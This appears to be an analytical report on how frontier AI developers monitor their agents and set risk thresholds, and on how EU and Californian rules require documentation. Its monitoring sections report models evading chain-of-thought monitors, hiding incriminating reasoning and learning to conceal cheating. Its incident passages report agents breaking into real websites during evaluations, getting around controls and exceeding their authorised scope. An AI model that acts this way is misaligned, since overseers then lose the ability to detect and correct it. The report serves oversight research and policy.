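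Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic generally monitored evaluations only by reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now also uses a classifier to check for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments.

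OpenAI has chosen broader coverage. For internal work with Astra and similar models, it monitors complete trajectories, which include all of a model's steps and its written reasoning. It also monitors all use of Astra by outside customers in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Full coverage removes the risk that a sample will miss concerning behaviour, but the monitor can still fail to detect it.

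### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitorability is how well someone reading this text can tell what the model is doing and why. It is valuable because a plan may appear in the reasoning before any action reveals it. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called this kind of monitoring "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

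A year later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models to GPT-6 Astra (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

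OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitor, and that the company saw no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Evading a monitor on instruction doesn't prove that the model does so unprompted. But the ability weakens the argument that a model with dangerous plans would give itself away, as do the later results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

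Lower monitorability also complicates other measurements. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose, hypothetically, that both models misbehave 100 times, and the monitor recognises 80 of Sol's violations but only 40 of Astra's because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Astra would receive half as many flags despite misbehaving equally often. OpenAI's separate alignment tests found Astra better at respecting boundaries, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how much.

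Monitoring can make a model's reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating but leave it out of its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. It also changed its classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. Stopping a run when a monitor flags a problem preserves most of the monitor's value, but training the model until the flags stop may destroy that value.

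Developers therefore also need evidence beyond the written reasoning. They can compare what a model wrote with what it did, or examine its internal activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's use of activation classifiers, which look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works.

### A million false alarms

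Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In an invented example, 100 of one billion conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 dangerous conversations and about one million harmless ones.

The filter raises 95 true alarms and about one million false ones, so roughly one alarm in 10,500 is real. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, d the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

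**share of alarms that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Because only one conversation in ten million is dangerous here (p), the false-flag rate f affects the reviewers' workload far more than the detection rate d. Cutting f to 0.01 per cent would remove 900,000 false alarms, while catching every dangerous conversation would add only five true ones.

Now the developer passes every alarm to a second, independent filter, which catches 90 per cent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. About 86 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so roughly one in 13 is now real, but the second filter has discarded nine or ten of the original 95 true alarms.

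| | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one filter | 95 | about 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| After two filters | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% |

Anthropic's researchers review about 50 of their own agents' trajectories a week by hand. At that pace, reviewing the alarms would take almost four centuries with one filter and about five months with two.

The main assumption is that the filters make errors independently. Two filters built on similar models may both wrongly flag the same harmless material, such as questions from chemistry students. If the second filter wrongly flags 10 per cent of the conversations that the first one wrongly flagged, 100,000 false alarms remain. The filters may also miss the same harmful material. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discards most of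 the true ones. He thinks this is probably tolerable if the losses are random and the behaviour recurs, but a real problem if they follow a pattern. That seems right, because a model that misbehaves often will eventually set off an alarm that the second stage keeps, unless that stage always discards the same kind of evidence.

The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on their consequences. Refusing to answer in one harmless conversation in a thousand is an annoyance, so a developer can reasonably let a single filter block answers automatically. But closing an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible.

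### What zero events can prove

Earlier examples gave upper limits for failure rates after tests without a single failure. For 10,000 clean runs, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate p at which such a result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

**(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05**

If a developer sees no events in 10,000 runs, the upper limit on the event rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.0003, or 300 events in a million runs. For any large number of runs n with no events, the upper limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without an event.

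thezvi mentions three break-ins at real websites in connection with 141,006 evaluation runs at Anthropic, or about one in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 10,000 runs would have an 81 per cent chance of showing no break-ins.

The limit of 0.03 per cent is also too low if the monitor misses events or the runs are not independent. If the monitor detects only half of the events, the true rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent. If a tester repeats 50 tasks 200 times each and the model always does the same thing on the same task, the 10,000 runs provide only as much information as 50, and the upper limit is about 6 per cent.

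### Four control indicators

These calculations point to four key control indicators that a developer should record for each kind of use.

**Share of activity covered.** The developer divides the activity its monitors read by all activity. It should take the total from an independent source, such as computing or billing records, because a monitor that is switched off doesn't record what it missed. At Anthropic, for example, one setting disabled both the biological classifiers and the logging of flags for contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A company-wide average can also mislead, because even at 99 per cent coverage the unmonitored 1 per cent may include the agents with the most access.

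**Detection rate on planted tests.** Nobody can count the dangerous events that a monitor missed in real traffic, but a developer can plant harmless imitations and count how many the monitor finds. If it finds 190 out of 200, the detection rate is 95 per cent, with a confidence interval of roughly 91 to 98 per cent. Real attackers may be more inventive than the people who write the tests, so this rate probably overstates how well the monitor would detect real attacks. Outsiders can help by looking for weaknesses. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

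The tests should cover every step up to and including the human decision. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Reviewers could get into that habit when they see a dozen false alarms for every true one, as in the example with two filters.

**Time to detection** is the time between an event and somebody recognising it. Anthropic's earliest breach in an evaluation, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. An average of such times is probably too low, because it leaves out events that nobody has found yet. Planted tests don't have this flaw, because the developer knows when it planted them.

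Time to response runs from the alarm until a person or an automated system stops the activity. eWeek reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because the process stops if staff are unsure. Thirty minutes is short compared with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for AISI's hardest cyber range, but an agent that already has the right password could do a lot in half an hour.

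Developers should report detection and response separately. The Next Web writes that when contractors obtained a key to some of Anthropic's models, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that this route to the models had been open for several weeks.

The indicators also have to be considered together, because shortfalls in coverage, detection and response time compound. If a developer covers 80 per cent of its traffic and detects 95 per cent of dangerous activity there, it detects 76 per cent overall. If a quarter of the responses then come too late, it stops only 57 per cent. The worked example for setting limits required safeguards that stop 87.5 per cent of attempts. To achieve that with a detection rate of 95 per cent, the developer would need to cover at least 92 per cent of its traffic and always respond in time.

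### Privacy and retention

A filter can check a conversation as it happens without storing anything, but recognising a pattern over several weeks requires a record. Suppose a group makes one revealing request every eight days, and an analyst needs to see three of them together to understand the plan. A 30-day log would contain three or four of these requests, while a 7-day log would never contain more than one.

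Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which affects customers whose current arrangements have it retain nothing. rud.is compares the argument for doing so to the ordinary case for keeping security logs, and raises the question of whether heavily regulated customers will leave. They would have good reasons to hesitate, because a hospital's prompts, for example, may contain patients' records, which could be stolen or used for another purpose if stored.

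Keeping transcripts also lets a developer correct its own mistakes. Anthropic could check the contractors' unfiltered exchanges only because it had kept the transcripts, rather than just what its classifiers flagged at the time. A model read every transcript and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Excluding those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate tests left 62, which staff read and found no clearly concerning misuse.

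Keeping only metadata, such as the times, volumes and accounts behind requests, is a partial compromise. Metadata can show that one group controls 50 accounts, but rarely whether the group is designing a vaccine or a weapon. It is probably most defensible to keep full records briefly for the models and functions that could contribute to catastrophe, strictly limit who may read them, and keep much less for everything else. If a customer insists that nothing be retained, the developer can still run filters in real time, but it should count that traffic separately in its coverage figures because it cannot check it for patterns that emerge over time.

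### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer can't see requests to that copy, close an account or add a filter later, and users can remove the safeguards that came with the model. For private copies, coverage falls to zero and the other three control indicators don't apply.

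The Code's list partly reflects this, limiting its example of monitoring hidden reasoning to models whose weights the public cannot download. A developer whose model weights are public can still run bug bounties, support research, talk to the people affected and look for traces in malware or on forums. If it also offers the model through its own service, it can log use there. But these methods mostly find misuse after it has had some effect, and an investigator may struggle to prove which model an attacker used. Watermarks, hidden statistical marks in a model's output, could help identify the model as long as nobody removes them.

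Samwald and colleagues suggest giving access in stages as one safety measure, for instance by holding back the weights at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. This is sensible, but monitoring results from the developer's own service are a poor guide to the risk from downloaded copies. Suppose 10 million conversations on the service include no dangerous event. By the rule of three, 10 billion conversations with downloaded copies could still include 3,000. Even that figure holds only if people behave the same way in private as they do on a service that monitors them and filters their requests, and malicious users have good reason to wait until they can download the model.

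Downloadable models also limit what monitoring other models can achieve. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, while a blogger at rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. This is an opinion rather than a test result, but if it is true for a particular dangerous task, close monitoring of Mythos 5 will mainly catch people who don't know about the alternative. Developers of monitored models should therefore track how far the best downloadable model lags behind theirs on each dangerous task.

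Weights can also be stolen, and a model's abilities can be copied by distillation, which means training another model on a large number of its answers. Monitoring can help prevent both, since the developer can see unusual data transfers or accounts that collect thousands of answers while the model is still on its systems. Once a developer has deliberately released the weights, it can withdraw its own service but not the copies, even if it learns a month later that the model is more dangerous than its tests suggested.

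## Thresholds and escalation: who must act, and when

Test scores and alarms reduce risk only if somebody acts on them. A developer therefore needs rules, written in advance, about when to test, which results require action, who decides and what has to stop. It also needs escalation, which means passing a finding to people who have the authority, and sometimes the duty, to act on it.

### From a test to a decision in the EU Code

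Under Measure 1.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, a signatory must describe and justify the trigger points at which it runs lighter evaluations. It can define these by time, by training compute, or by changes in who can use the model, how much computing power it runs on or which tools it has. Suppose a developer tests every three months and gives its model a browser two weeks after a test. With only a calendar trigger, the change would go untested for another ten or eleven weeks, whereas a trigger for new tools would prompt a test the same day.

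The lighter evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's full standards. The signatory must look more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment, depending on the results of these evaluations and on what it learns from post-market monitoring and serious incidents. It must always carry out a full assessment before release.

The signatory then compares the risk with its tiers under Measure 4.1. The tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities, although the signatory may add propensities or estimates of risk. The comparison must include a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that the model will improve after the test, that the testers did not bring out its full ability, and that people will get around the safeguards or switch them off.

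The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no number. If a tier starts at 60 per cent on a hacking test, one signatory could act at 55 per cent and another at 30, and both could argue that their margins were appropriate. Each would have to explain its margin to the AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is useful because signatories must write down in advance what would change their minds.

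Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, the signatory must make them acceptable before it proceeds. It must add safeguards, assess the model again and, where necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall it.

The requirement is strictly worded and covers development as well as release, but the signatory sets the tiers, chooses the margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. The AI Office receives the signatory's reasoning by the time of release and doesn't have to approve it beforehand.

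Measure 8.1 divides the responsibility inside the company. A signatory can satisfy it with this arrangement:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research and products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
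| Assuring the board that the system works | Internal auditors, with outside ones where appropriate |

Suppose the head of research wants to keep training a model that scores just below a tier, and the chief risk officer thinks the margin is too small. The risk officer can object, but the Code doesn't give them a veto. An auditor can tell the board if the company is ignoring its own rules. Measure 8.3 describes signs of a healthy risk culture, such as staff being able to challenge decisions and the company not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. Such a culture helps an objection reach the board, which can still overrule it.

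### Where to put the alert threshold

A developer may need months to build the safeguards that a tier requires. An alert threshold, set below the tier, gives the developer time to build them before a model reaches the tier. How far below the tier to set the threshold depends on how fast the capability grows and how often the developer tests for it.

IAPS's *After Mythos* gives four months as the doubling time for model performance in general. If a capability grows at that pace and the developer tests it every six months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. The alert threshold should therefore be 1 ÷ 2.8, or about 35 per cent, of the tier. If it were higher, a model could pass one test without an alert and be beyond the tier by the next.

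An alert threshold that allows only for the six months of growth between tests leaves almost no time to respond. A model at 34 per cent of the tier sets off no alert, but by the next test it has reached 96 per cent and will cross the tier in about a week. If safeguards then take two months to build, the developer has to allow for eight months of growth. Capability grows by a factor of four in that time, so the alert threshold falls to 25 per cent. A model at 24 per cent would reach 68 per cent by the next test, which would set off the alert, and 96 per cent by the time the safeguards were ready.

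In general:

**alert threshold = tier ÷ 2^((months between tests + months to build safeguards) ÷ months per doubling)**

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Alert threshold, as a share of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | none | 35% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 25% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 2 months | 59% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 12.5% |
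| 3 months | 6 months | 2 months | 16% |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2 months | 50% |

An alert set at 25 per cent can come eight months before the model reaches the tier, and the developer may spend that time building safeguards for a danger that arrives late or not at all. If the developer tests monthly, it can set the alert at 59 per cent instead, which is probably the better choice when the test is cheap and automatic.

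The formula assumes that the capability grows at a steady, known rate. If it doubles every three months instead of four, a model just below 25 per cent reaches the tier by the next test, two months before the safeguards are ready. An error of this size is realistic, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability fell from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. That change would have lowered the threshold in this example from 50 to 31 per cent.

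Growth may also come in jumps, as it did for complete solutions of AISI's hardest cyber range. A model can then go from triggering no alert to exceeding the tier between two tests, whatever the average pace of growth.

The scale must also suit the calculation. If a tier is set at a time horizon of 40 hours, 25 per cent of it is 10 hours, which reaches the tier after doubling twice. A score of 60 per cent on a fixed set of exercises can't double, because the maximum is 100 per cent. Developers that define their tiers by such scores need to estimate from earlier models how quickly the score rises.

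Finally, the formula assumes that the test measures everything the model can do. If poor elicitation brings out only half of the model's ability, the threshold must be halved again, from 25 to 12.5 per cent. METR's estimates for Sol differed by a factor of 24 depending on how it counted cheating, and no practical margin can cover that much uncertainty. Then the developer should assume that the model may already have reached the tier and apply the rules for that situation.

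### What the companies' frameworks require

Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold meant to show that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which internal governance bodies review. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025.

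OpenAI's High tier can serve as a warning for Critical, though the company has no separate alert threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires a model at High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys it. At Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designates, who then decides. The board can reverse the decision.

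OpenAI also has two thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for the Californian and EU rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or one billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Staff would need to know which framework applies before they could say whether anyone had to act.

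Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and weakened its commitment to pause.

| Rules | What calls for action | Who decides | Who can object or overrule | What must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A risk that is unacceptable or foreseeably soon will be | The signatory | Risk officer and auditors can object; the board oversees | Development, release or use, until the risk is acceptable |
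| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group advises; the board can reverse | Release at High, and also development at Critical, until safeguards suffice |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold, then a critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | The same bodies review the response plan | Public release at a critical level, until those bodies accept the case for safety |
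| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board oversees | Development, until safeguards are adequate |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among the components they share. None of the frameworks in the table gives an outsider the power to stop a model.

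A developer that wrongly places a model above a tier loses sales, but if it wrongly places the model below, most of the harm falls on other people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argued that developers needed to be accountable for placing models too low, and that the companies had not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds. She was writing mainly about the first version of Anthropic's policy, but her point about accountability still applies to the other policies.

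### How the rules worked for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its Critical tier for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened security controls. It declared the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions.

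The phrase "cannot rule out" worked like a safety margin, because OpenAI tightened security on the possibility that Astra was Critical. Had it waited for proof, it would have had no reason under the framework to do so until 1 September, 25 days later.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning in February, when it launched its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, about seven months before it declared Astra Critical. That is much longer than the two months the worked example allows for safeguards, yet some of the work on Astra still fell short of the new controls in August. Either the preparation started late or Critical safeguards take more than seven months to build.

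It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its framework exactly. The framework requires the company to halt development at Critical until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. OpenAI paused the work that fell short and continued the rest. This complied with the framework if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards and if "cannot rule out" did not yet count as Critical. A strict reader could dispute both points, and the framework does not assign anyone outside the company to settle them.

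OpenAI also stopped work several times for other reasons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the August pauses. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in September the company halted training and tests of its strongest models to work on safety and security. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

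| Step in 2026 | What lay behind it | Written threshold or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August: pause of Astra work under weaker security | Possible Critical cyber capability | Mainly the threshold, applied early |
| August: two-week pause of deployment-focused reinforcement learning, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach and the security work after it | Mainly judgement |
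| 3 September: release with restricted cyber functions | Critical designation | The threshold required safeguards; judgement chose them |
| September: pause of training and testing for the most capable models | Agents that got around controls | Judgement |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | A model that did not reliably stay within its scope | Judgement |

The judgements in this table were cautious and had drawbacks for OpenAI, but they also show a gap in its framework. OpenAI creates High and Critical tiers only for risks that meet five criteria, including that the risk is measurable. In April 2025 it put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among its "research categories", which have no such tiers. The failures behind the September decisions belong largely in those categories, so no tier set how often a model could exceed its scope before the company had to stop.

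Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its scope in 2 per cent of difficult tasks. OpenAI could not have determined from the tiers whether to shelve it, fix it or release it with a warning. Two reasonable executives could have disagreed, and one under pressure to meet a launch date could have talked himself into releasing it. The EU Code is stricter. It names four risks, including loss of control, and signatories must define a measurable tier for each.

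On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits that could fill the gap. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, making it a threshold for a control rather than a capability. For example, developers might agree not to train a more capable model until their monitors caught 95 per cent of planted violations.

Depending on where the threshold was set, such a rule could have delayed Astra, whose written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. According to Anews, OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

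### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic had responded differently to the same problem by dropping its long-standing pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

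Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still holds this view. In a post on 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

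The argument has some force. If an equally capable rival carries on, a pause by one company reduces the total risk by less than it appears to. A promise that a company would break under pressure also isn't worth much. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But the new condition removes the commitment just when it would be needed. Suppose three developers would each pause only with a six-month lead, and all three are within two months of each other. None of them has to pause, even if they all have dangerous models and would prefer to stop. Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Outsiders will also find it much harder to check a threshold that depends on a company's private estimate of its lead.

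Anthropic has slowed down since then without a written duty to do so. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer, and Amodei wrote in November that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race. But if capabilities double every four months, they grow by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Anthropic also decides alone when such a delay ends.

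Amodei now wants the law to do some of what the pledge once did. His proposals include safety thresholds that every company would have to meet before advancing its models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. In the worked example, a 60-day wait would be roughly long enough to build safeguards against that one use. Critics quoted by Common Dreams think his proposals fall short. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

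### Who should set the tiers?

If companies can rewrite their own thresholds, an obvious remedy is to have the government set them. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the US Senate for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". The coalition argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies disclose only what they choose to.

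*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies draw up a common hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners embedded in the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

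The proposal follows the example of nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, where the government sets the hazard categories and biosafety levels. Each company now defines its tiers in its own way, which a common scale would fix. It would also stop a company from changing its own threshold when a model got close to it.

The analogy is weaker for measurement. An inspector can determine how much plutonium a building holds, and laboratories usually know which pathogen they are handling, but nobody can measure a model's danger in that way. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected to a federal plan for relying on evaluation methods and loss-of-control metrics that did not yet exist. The same objection applies to the hazard scale. AISI needed five months to build a single cyber range, and six months are allowed for the whole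 scale. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold.

The gaps in measurement are a good reason to begin with cyberattacks, for which the tests are best, and to let the agencies revise the scale often. They are a weaker reason to leave the companies to define the tiers, because the companies face the same gaps and set thresholds anyway.

California is considering a similar division of labour. A state report that Governor Newsom presented on 18 November recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and have the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Licensed private organisations would turn the standards into tests (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). This seems sensible, because a legislature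 can decide how much danger to accept but can't update a hacking test every few months. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

The report also proposes giving officials emergency power to order a company to halt a model at once if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

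Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It could do so only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over one billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Anthropic's June policy framework had a fourth category, automated research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, but the draft bill's power to block a model does not cover it.

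Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. OpenAI supports that bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

An emergency power can't replace tiers, because it applies much later. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but nobody had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. A judge applying Anthropic's test would probably have had no grounds to act, whereas a binding tier could have required better security that day.

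When governments set the tiers, the largest developers may shape them. A September paper that Bogen co-wrote for the Center for Democracy & Technology warns of capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Publishing the reasons for each tier would make such influence easier to spot.

For now, the main thresholds in the United States are the companies' own. The accord their chief executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged "self-policing". Democrats will control Congress from January and want to set limits, but they would still have to deal with a president who has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

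## What is written down: frameworks, model reports, risk reports and logs

Companies set most of the thresholds and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. Outsiders can check the decision later only if somebody recorded the measurement, the threshold and the reasons at the time. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the companies' own policies all call for records, and the companies write almost all of them.

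| Document and author | Readers | Contents | Timing | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (EU signatory) | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Tiers, trigger points, safeguards, forecasts, responsibilities | At least two weeks before release; assessed yearly or sooner | – |
| Model Report (EU signatory) | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Reasons for accepting the risk, test results, samples, safeguards | By release; then usually every six months for the most capable models | – |
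| Supporting documentation (EU signatory) | AI Office, on request | Architecture, integration, evaluations, safeguards | Kept up to date | 10 years after release |
| Framework (large developer, SB 53) | Public | Approach to ten matters | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Redacted text: 5 years |
| Transparency report (frontier developer, SB 53) | Public | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk assessments | By release | Redacted text: 5 years |
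| Internal-use summary (large developer, SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | – |
| System card (developer) | Public | One model's tests and safeguards | Usually at release | – |
| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Public; at least 200 staff see it unredacted | Risks across models, and reasons for proceeding | Every three to six months | – |
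| Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic) | Staff; public, with redactions | Goals for better safeguards | Updated as goals change | Past versions stay online |
| Logs (developer) | Mostly staff | Prompts, outputs, scores, alarms | Continuous | Mostly the company's choice |

A dash means that the rules set no period for that document.

### The EU's Framework and Model Report

In the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, the Framework explains how a signatory manages risk in general, and a Model Report explains how it does so for a particular model. The Framework includes a forecast of when the signatory will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached, and the assumptions behind that forecast. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework or an update. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of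 what changed and why.

Signatories must also regularly assess whether they have followed their Framework, and record any lapses. Anthropic published a list of such lapses in 2024, before the Code existed. In its log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The change may be reasonable, or the company may have relaxed a rule because it had broken it, and outsiders could not have raised that question without the published record.

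A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model. In the report, it has to:

- describe the model, its uses and the principles it is supposed to follow (Measure 7.1);
- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed (7.2);
- give all the relevant test results and methods, and describe the safeguards and their limits (7.3);
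- include any available reports from outside evaluators, or justify not having used any (7.4);
- report developments that materially change the wider risk, such as a model whose reasoning people find harder to read (7.5).

The AI Office can check later whether any of the conditions for failure has arisen. Anthropic discusses observations that could change its assessment in a comparable section of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

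Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples show the AI Office what a test looked like, but five are unlikely to include rare behaviour. If a model breaks its limits in 2 per cent of runs, the chance that five random runs include a violation is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. The AI Office would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The Office can ask for a larger sample, and the signatory must always include runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

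A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. New tools, further training or a near miss could provide such grounds. The signatory must also send updates on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The AI Office must get each update within five business days after the update is confirmed. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, it can accept a report up to 15 business days late, provided the signatory first sends an interim version that includes the justification.

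The ten-year retention rule in Measure 10.1 applies to detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, integration, evaluations and safeguards. Signatories must also keep track of their key risk decisions, but the Code introduces this duty after the ten-year rule and doesn't clearly say that those records must be kept for ten years. The rule also doesn't clearly cover full test transcripts. Measure 10.2 requires public summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

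### California's three documents

Under SB 53, the California Legislature requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten matters:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use;
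5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
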